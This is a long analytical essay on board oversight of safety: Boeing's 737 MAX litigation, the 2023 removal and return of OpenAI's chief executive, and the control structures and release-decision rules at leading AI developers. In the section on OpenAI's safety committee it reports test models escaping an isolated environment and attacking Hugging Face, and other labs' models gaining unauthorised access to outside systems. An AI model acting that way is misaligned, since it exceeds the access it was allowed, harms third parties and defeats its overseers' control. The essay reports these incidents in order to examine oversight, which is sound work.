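### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors. In September 2021, Morgan Zurn, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, allowed most of the suit to go ahead (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021).

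Taking the shareholders' account as true, as courts do at that stage, Zurn found both kinds of breach. Before the Lion Air crash, the board had set up no system of its own to monitor and report on safety. Between the crashes, it ignored warnings about the aircraft. According to JD Supra, the shareholders alleged that directors had focused too much on rapid production. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives, so the case was about what the board had failed to do.

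Much of the evidence against the directors was what was missing from the company's records. Shareholders can ask for a company's internal records before they sue, and Zurn held that it was reasonable to assume that evidence helpful to the directors did not exist if it was missing from those records, as Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) noted. A board that discussed safety but kept no record of it would be in much the same position as one that never discussed it.

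The parties settled that November, and the court approved the terms early in 2022. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to change how its board worked. Zurn (2026), in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, lists the main changes:

- an Aerospace Safety Committee of the board, made up of independent directors
- a new safety organisation inside the company that reports to the chief engineer and to that committee
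- regular safety reports to the committee and the full board
- at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety
- separate people as chief executive and chair of the board

These changes follow much the same logic as Ellul and Yerramilli's index. They let safety staff reach the board without depending on the chief executive's choice of topics, and they added directors who could understand what they heard.

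Then, in January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet, apparently because of poor manufacturing. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. This time the records showed that the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Its safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Directors had heard that Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70% of each 737 MAX, was supplying defective parts, and in October 2023 they had approved $100 million to support the supplier. The board had also agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

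Zurn wrote that Delaware law does not make directors liable merely because a general risk came true. None of the reports had warned Boeing's directors of continuing violations of the law or an approaching disaster, and many had nothing to do with the cause of the blowout. The reforms clearly changed what the directors heard and how often. Whether they made Boeing's aircraft safer is harder to tell, since one company's record cannot show how many accidents would have happened without them. The blowout does show that a board can follow safety closely and still miss the fault that causes an accident.

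### What these suits cannot do

The duty of oversight is meant to protect the company and its stockholders. In the 2021 ruling, Zurn acknowledged that the passengers and their families were the main victims of the crashes, but said that corporate law also recognises "another set of victims: Boeing as an enterprise, and its stockholders", according to Fortune (2021). The $237.5 million therefore went to Boeing. In the invented launch, a successful suit could recover at most the company's own $50 million loss, and none of the $1 billion.

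Other parts of the law make the company bear more of the cost of the harm. To settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX, Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay a penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation. Together, these come to over nine times what the shareholders' suit recovered. Like the compensation in the launch table, such payments give even a board that thinks only of profit a reason to spend money on safety.

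Shareholders also seldom win. Judges still call this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stressed how unusual the facts at Blue Bell were. Directors do well under the test if they have a reporting system and read what it produces, whether or not they strike the right balance between profit and danger. If the invented company's directors had studied the 10% risk carefully and the launch was legal, a court would probably not hold them liable for approving it.

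A lawsuit is also possible only after a disaster. The hypothetical launch goes well nine times out of ten, and then nobody has a loss to sue over, no matter how little the directors knew about the danger. Boeing created its safety committee only after both crashes.

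## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was reinstated, and most of those directors left the board. The dismissal is the best-known use of a board's power at an AI developer. Much of the evidence about it emerged in 2025 and 2026 through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018.

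### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every subject, benefits all of humanity. Its founders later decided that they needed a for-profit arm to attract talented staff and raise large sums, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). OpenAI reorganised in 2019, and the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation. Microsoft became the main investor, pledging up to $13 billion and supplying the computing power to build the models.

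Because nonprofits have no owners, OpenAI's investors had money at stake but could not vote the directors out. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Most of OpenAI's directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity. Such a board was free to refuse a launch like the one in the last section's example, which benefited shareholders but harmed outsiders.

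The board still depended on the chief executive for information. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that the structure was meant to resist investor pressure but needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed. Another director, Helen Toner, learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, according to trial coverage by Robertson and Lopatto (2026).

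### Five days in November

By then the board had six members. Altman sat on it with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The independent directors were McCauley, Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. On 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

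They announced the decision the next day, a Friday. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work. It gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he quit. O'Brien (2023) reported that Microsoft's first public response was to say it remained committed to Murati and her team.

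Over the weekend, investors and staff pressed for Altman's return. Sutskever later testified that the directors talked briefly with Anthropic, a rival developer, about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Meanwhile, Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

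By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed after publicly regretting his vote. He later said he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. The three independent directors held out for one more day.

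Altman returned four days after his removal. The new board consisted of the technology executive Bret Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* shows that the staff letter had suggested Taylor by name. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

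### Competing accounts of the reasons

The former directors have said they gradually lost trust in Altman. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). McCauley said the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what he said.

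For at least a year, Sutskever had considered removing Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that described a "consistent pattern of lying", as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported. In an October 2025 deposition, he said that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman, and that several departures had produced one. This supports the view that a board's make-up matters, since one more ally of Altman's on the board might have prevented the vote.

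The deposition also exposed weaknesses in the memo. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose treatment it described. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was not always candid with her. But she worked for his return and, according to Field (2026) in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, described her concerns as "completely management related". Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

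The closest to a neutral account is the review by WilmerHale, a law firm that a committee of the new board hired in December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published, they attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. They also concluded that the board's public explanation had been accurate, and that the directors had acted within their discretion although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings call for some caution because the committee belonged to a board formed only after the old one gave way, but the summary does not entirely favor Altman.

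Later testimony complicates the finding on safety. Murati said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Sutskever's memo raised the same episode, though he said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (2026), a summary of Farrow and Marantz's investigation for The New Yorker, also lists deception about safety protocols among the memo's allegations.

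These accounts can all be true. Directors may doubt what a chief executive tells them about safety checks without believing that any particular product is dangerous. But for a board whose mission concerns safety, the two worries are closely related. Schizer testified that a board could not accept the release of a model without its safety review, followed by a false claim that no review had been needed, even if the model later proved safe. He was giving an opinion based on facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove.

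Most of the witnesses also had something at stake. Altman was a defendant, Murati now runs a competing company, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the court did not have to decide whether the directors had been right about Altman, because the claims concerned the alleged betrayal of OpenAI's charitable purpose.

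### How staff and investors overturned a lawful decision

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody had the power to dismiss them, but they still lost, partly because they explained so little. In a letter quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, staff complained that OpenAI's leaders had asked many times for specific facts and had never received any written evidence. The board had 52 pages of evidence in a memo from Sutskever. He had sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and had kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would make the discussions "disappear".

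The vote depended on secrecy, so nobody outside the boardroom was ready to defend the result. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Murati could have told employees that her own complaints had contributed to the decision, but according to Toner, she showed no interest in doing so and would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* reported that Murati blamed the directors, who in her view had not followed a trustworthy process and had put the company at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

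The staff could also leave together, and many held shares in the for-profit arm. Suppose an engineer's shares are worth $1 million if OpenAI stays intact and nothing if it collapses. If she resigns alone, she gives up her job and changes nothing. But if she expects 700 colleagues to leave, she expects her shares to become worthless whether or not she stays, so she may as well leave too if another job is waiting. Signing a letter that threatens resignation is less risky than resigning, alone or with others. The employees wrote that they would leave "imminently" unless the directors resigned, but signing did not bind anyone to leave, and the engineer keeps her $1 million if the threat works.

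Employees' equity could be worth a lot. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that his was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026), though the company was worth far more by then than in 2023. This does not prove that money motivated the signatories. In their letter they objected to the board's competence, and Sutskever said he had not worried about his own equity. No one knows how many would have left. The directors were reportedly prepared to find out on the Monday, but they gave way before anyone had to resign.

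Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable by guaranteeing them jobs. According to an analysis in Fortune (2023), this guarantee and the prospect of losing the staff ended the board's resistance. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in 2026 that he had never demanded Altman's reinstatement and that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while preparing to hire OpenAI's people if necessary. Musk's lawyer maintained that Nadella had been instrumental in both Altman's return and the choice of the new board. The offer had the same effect on either account. Aghion and colleagues suggested that an investor needs a voice in the company or a credible threat to sell. Microsoft had no vote on the directors, but it could hire away OpenAI's staff.

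The directors also had no substitute for what Microsoft supplied. OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers, and other investors were already considering legal action. People disagree about whether the mission required so much outside support. OpenAI's lawyers used McCauley's and Murati's testimony to show that its leaders had thought massive investment necessary. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted that commercial products needed the computing power but said the mission did not necessarily need it.

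This dependence undercut a nonprofit board's strongest threat, which is to let the business fail. OpenAI's executives told the directors that losing Altman would destroy the company, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission, as both the staff letter and Sutskever's deposition record. In principle she had a point, since a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe might do better to close than to build something dangerous. But if OpenAI had collapsed that week, much of the staff would probably have moved to Microsoft and continued similar work under Altman, Brockman and a board that answers to shareholders, so the directors would have lost control of the research without stopping it.

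### Which position the case supports

The outcome partly fits the sceptical view that boards seldom make the real decisions. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a successful chief executive gains the bargaining power to obtain friendlier directors. ChatGPT's success had made Altman very hard to replace, and he returned under a new board. But directors in the model concede quietly, whereas OpenAI's directors voted to dismiss Altman and then resisted their own staff for days.

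Altman also did not get everything he might have wanted. D'Angelo stayed, and in March 2024 the new board added three directors, a committee on the company's mission and an anonymous hotline for employees' concerns. The hotline gives directors a source of information other than the chief executive, much as Boeing's safety reports did. It is less clear how much changed in practice. Murati testified that Altman kept managing as before, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*, and Campbell worried that the new directors had less safety experience than those who had left.

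The case provides little evidence about how boards affect risky innovation. If WilmerHale's finding is right, the directors were not trying to slow or stop a project, so their defeat is not evidence that boards hold such projects back. A chief executive who returns after being dismissed may have less to fear from the next board and so may take more risks, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have released under Murati or Shear.

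Whether a better-prepared board would have prevailed is also uncertain. WilmerHale found that the directors had rushed, without conducting a full inquiry, notifying the main stakeholders in advance or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever blamed the rush on their inexperience. Directors who had questioned the witnesses themselves, secured Murati's public support and spoken to Microsoft beforehand might have kept enough of the staff to prevail. But each additional person they consulted could have warned Altman, who might then have rallied his supporters before the vote. Preparation also would not have changed Microsoft's ownership of the computers OpenAI relied on.

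Market Basket's directors dismissed the grocery chain's successful chief executive in 2025, and the decision stood. They had the support of sisters who together held a majority of the votes. OpenAI's directors had no owners who could remove or support them. The board's poor explanation, a united staff and an investor ready to hire them all coincided in the same week, so the case cannot show which of these was decisive. Separating them would require a board that explained itself well but still faced an investor like Microsoft, or one that explained itself badly to employees who could not all move to another employer together. OpenAI can no longer provide that comparison because it replaced this structure in October 2025, as Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

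## Who controls the leading AI developers now

Since November 2023, OpenAI has replaced the structure that its directors could not defend, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public without giving the buyers control of most board seats. Founders still control Google, Meta and SpaceX. The companies differ in who picks the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, who decides to release a new AI model and who can halt a release.

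### A duty to balance

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. In its share-sale prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic defines its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The hypothetical launch in the section on outsiders earned shareholders $85 million on average and cost other people $100 million. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh that cost and may reject the launch because of it, but nobody outside the company can replace them if they approve it. Anthropic acknowledged this weakness in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explaining that the legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

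### Anthropic's shares and seats

Anthropic's answer was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, according to CNA. The Trust holds one of five classes of shares:

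| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
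| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a simple majority usually decides. Four founders can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote no matter how many shares other investors buy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot do so alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus.

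The first draft of the prospectus had no founders' share, and Anthropic added it later without an expiry date, as The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) noted. The share can still lapse. A founder leaves the group by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. The Trust would then keep its four seats, and Class A shareholders would elect the other directors. The directors would serve staggered terms.

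Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because its founders hold more than half of the general votes. Such companies are exempt from the requirements to have an independent majority on the board and independent committees for pay and nominations. Balsmeier and colleagues used these requirements to study innovation. Anthropic's board may well have an independent majority anyway, depending on whom the Trust appoints.

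The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit pointed out, but the four directors it elects could outvote the other three to dismiss him. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, traced this majority to April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan. By early October one of those four board seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026). The board then had three directors elected by the Trust and three others, so the Trust had lost its majority, and the chief executive could break ties.

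The trustees choose their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this might help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

### Who can overrule the Trust

In 2023 a large enough majority of stockholders could change the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic intended this as a safeguard for investors, and the required majority was to grow over time. An early critic argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that outsiders knew too little about these terms to tell whether the Trust had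 any real power.

Anthropic has since published the trust agreement, which answers part of the complaint. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. Employees vote through their Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker described the structure as very hard to change because several parties must agree. Both can be right, since founders and employees who work together every day may agree more readily than unconnected investors would.

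TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that during OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. OpenAI's employees had no vote, so they had to threaten to leave. If directors elected by the Trust dismissed Amodei today, founders and staff who objected could try to change the Trust without resigning. The Trust is therefore weaker when founders and employees unite behind the chief executive than when they disagree with each other.

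Other investors have little power to make the Trust keep to its terms. To enforce them in court, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep that stake until the case ends, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Smaller investors have to rely on the trustees, the company or the holder of the founders' share, which have their own enforcement rights.

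### Release decisions at Anthropic

Before Anthropic releases a model, a team at the company examines whether it could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company decides case by case whether to delay the model, limit access to it or keep it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee this work.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether the resulting plan to develop or release a model may go ahead. The board and the Trust must both approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger.

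That exception covers an argument that will tempt a company under competitive pressure. Suppose a new model would make a certain kind of attack easier, but a competitor's model has already made it almost as easy. Anthropic could reason that its release adds little risk, and every rival could reason the same way about the next release. At that point, the approval rule brings in people who do not run the business. The rule does not apply when the chief executive simply judges the safeguards adequate.

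Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI, asked how Anthropic would settle a disagreement between its managers, the board and the Trust, and who checks that managers obtain the required approvals first. The prospectus leaves both questions open. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on releases. Because Anthropic is a Delaware company, its directors could order a halt to a release anyway, but they would have to know about the release.

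The company has a record of restraint. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and has chosen not to build image and video generators, partly to save computing power for safety research. It also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests. Mowshowitz, however, thought the prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and that the Trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

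A developer can face financial pressure even when its investors have no vote. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so a long delay might cost Anthropic more than lost sales. Sharma suggested that boards work out what a 90-day delay would do to their finances before they approve a launch. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. If that sum fell due evenly over seven years, 90 days would cost about $28 billion. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. It could afford such a pause, so the stronger pressure probably comes from rivals that would not pause.

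### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns about 26% of the equity and holds a special class of shares with the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Catherine Bracy pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board. Bracy belongs to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that have criticised the restructuring.

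The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan and agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main ones:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and has an effective right to approve or reject the company's actions on these matters.
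- The committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board and may observe every meeting of the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one other director must also sit only on the foundation's board.
- The foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors.

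The first condition is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's directors would have to weigh the shareholders' gain from the hypothetical launch against the harm. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that gain if the danger counted as a safety or security issue. OpenAI has not publicly defined those terms. A model that helps hackers would surely count, but it is less clear whether the condition covers a chatbot that lonely users come to depend on.

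The last condition gives California advance notice but no veto. The state could still take a dispute over the agreement to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

### The committee's record

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its plan for judging whether a model is safe to release. Under the framework, a group of staff assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision. The foundation's committee can then intervene.

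Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, reported the testimony in a September review. It found the testimony encouraging but noted that Kolter did not explain when or why the committee had acted.

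The same review questioned whether the committee learns enough to use its powers. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The company realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face made it public.

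Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. The failure happened before any release, so the power to halt releases could not have prevented it. The committee also oversees model development, but there it relies on staff to report problems, as Boeing's directors did. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee's part-time members have their own staff. It acknowledged that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but judged OpenAI's case the most serious.

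OpenAI replied that the committee would oversee its investigation. In August the company announced new safeguards, a revision of the Preparedness Framework and a slower pace of training in the meantime. The critics welcomed this but objected that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025 and was revising it only after a serious incident. Another watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI in February of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release (Fortune, 2026).

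### Two boards with the same people

The foundation's control of the company also depends on who sits on the foundation's board. In September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the foundation wanted to remove the company's directors for ignoring safety, most of the voters would be deciding on their own removal. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also ran companies that were large customers of OpenAI.

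Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that directors who serve on both boards may find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considered the agreement much better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit with little to do except make grants. OpenAI agreed to train these directors every year on their separate duties to each board.

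That September the foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI. He can observe the company's board but has no vote there. His appointment seems to meet the purpose of the condition about a second director who sits only on the foundation's board, though the agreement refers to a "current" director and he joined after it was made. The two foundation-only directors are still a small minority of the foundation's board. Their influence will depend largely on the safety committee, where a few members can delay a release without a vote of the full board.

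### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued over OpenAI's charitable purpose in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued.

Other critics petitioned California's attorney general with some of the same arguments. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter that May that it complied fully with the law and that many of the petition's arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The restructuring went ahead before Musk's case came to trial, and Musk lost in May 2026.

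The outcome left the 2025 structure in place, so the foundation's power depends on the company's charter and the promises to the two states. Those promises may soon be tested because OpenAI has begun the process of listing its shares. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the foundation's right to appoint directors and the committee's contractual rights would both survive a listing. The California attorney general's office told Bracy's coalition that it was still investigating OpenAI.

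### Developers under a founder's control

No trust or foundation chooses directors at the other three leading American developers. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its head answers to Alphabet's management. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, went public in 2026 on terms that concentrated power with Musk, its chief executive.

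Meta is the clearest example of how such control can affect a company's critics. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, where Mark Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat any proposal. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. A lawsuit in Delaware now challenges a change to Meta's share structure that would preserve his control.

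A controlling founder could also use this power to halt a dangerous model at once, without persuading a board or risking dismissal. But nobody else at these companies can overrule the founder as freely.

| Developer | Who picks the directors? | Who can dismiss the chief executive? | Who decides on a release? | Who can halt one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust picks four. Shareholders pick three, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders | The board, where the Trust's four directors form a majority if all their seats are filled | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | The same two people, or the board. The Trust can refuse approval in that one case or replace its directors |
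| OpenAI | The foundation's board | The company's board, whose members the foundation can replace | The chief executive or someone he designates | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, as well as the company's own managers and board |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders pick Alphabet's board, with about half of the votes held by the founders | Alphabet's management and board | Google's management | Google's management or Alphabet's board |
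| Meta | Shareholders, with a majority of the votes held by Zuckerberg | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace | Management under Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, or a board that he can replace |
| SpaceX's AI division | Shareholders, with control held by Musk | The board, under Musk's control | Management under Musk | Musk, or a board under his control |

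## Which findings carry over to AI developers

A finding about ordinary companies applies to an AI developer only if its cause is also present there. Some causes clearly are, since AI developers also have part-time directors who learn about the business from its managers. Others are weaker or missing, and at least one may have the opposite effect.

### Which failures a board should forgive

Manso showed that people are more willing to try new methods when an early failure won't cost them their job. In his model, a failure is a project that doesn't work, and the company bears the loss. The head of an AI developer can also fail by losing customers to a rival while she holds a model back for safety tests, or by releasing a model that hurts people. Protecting her job after a costly delay makes her more willing to delay, while protecting it after a harmful release makes her more willing to release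 a model that might be unsafe.

Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 2% chance of a serious accident, after which the board would dismiss the chief executive. Three more months of testing would remove the danger but give a rival a 30% chance of taking the lead, and the board would dismiss her in half of those cases. If she cares only about her job, she releases the model now, because delay carries a 15% chance of dismissal. Complete job security would remove both risks to her job, but her shares would then probably lead her to release early. Delay becomes the safer choice for her only if the board makes a narrower promise, to keep her if she loses the lead for a documented safety reason. The board can keep that promise only if it knows why the model was late, and it usually relies on her for that information.

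The fear of dismissal matters less where nobody can dismiss the person in charge, as at Meta and SpaceX. The studies of supervoting shares suggest that secure founders back more inventive research. These studies counted patents, though, so they don't show whether a secure founder would also hold back a dangerous product.

Dismissal is also a weak threat to researchers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that skilled AI developers find new jobs easily. They have more to lose from giving up unvested shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". He left without any shares because he had been there four months and staff must stay six before any vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.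 A colleague with a large unvested grant would give up much more by resigning.

The evidence on American dismissal law is more useful here than Manso's model. Patents rose in states where employers could no longer fire people to avoid paying them. A developer could likewise promise that nobody will lose unvested shares for reporting a danger, which would protect the person who reports it but not whoever caused it.

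### Familiar work may not be safe work

When companies moved to independent boards, they patented more in fields they already knew but did not produce more breakthroughs. At an AI developer, outside directors' preference for familiar work could speed up the most dangerous research rather than slow it, because the familiar work is training larger versions of existing models. Schuett (2023) warned in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow. Controlling those models reliably was still an unsolved problem. Outside directors can also judge the next large model against rivals' more easily than they can judge an unusual safety project.

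Stricter directors might also mostly change what a company writes down. The extra patents seem to have come largely from filing on work already under way, and an AI developer could likewise improve its published safety framework without making its AI safer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment from any of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%.

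Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and that companies may not do what their frameworks promise. A board that wants to show progress could therefore raise its company's score largely by editing a document, as easily as a patent department can raise its count of applications by splitting one invention into two.

The opposite complaint is that strict boards would delay products that help people. Schuett accepts that more checking means slower releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks an internal auditor would plausibly have found flaws in OpenAI's methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months.

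If a model would be worth $4 billion a year to its users, delaying its release by three months would cost them $1 billion. If an accident would cost $100 billion, the delay is worthwhile once it cuts the chance of that accident by more than one percentage point. Nobody can measure a change that small, so directors who want to wait and directors who want to release can each defend their own estimate. During a delay, users can turn to a rival's model, so they lose less by waiting, but the delay also prevents less harm if that model is just as dangerous.

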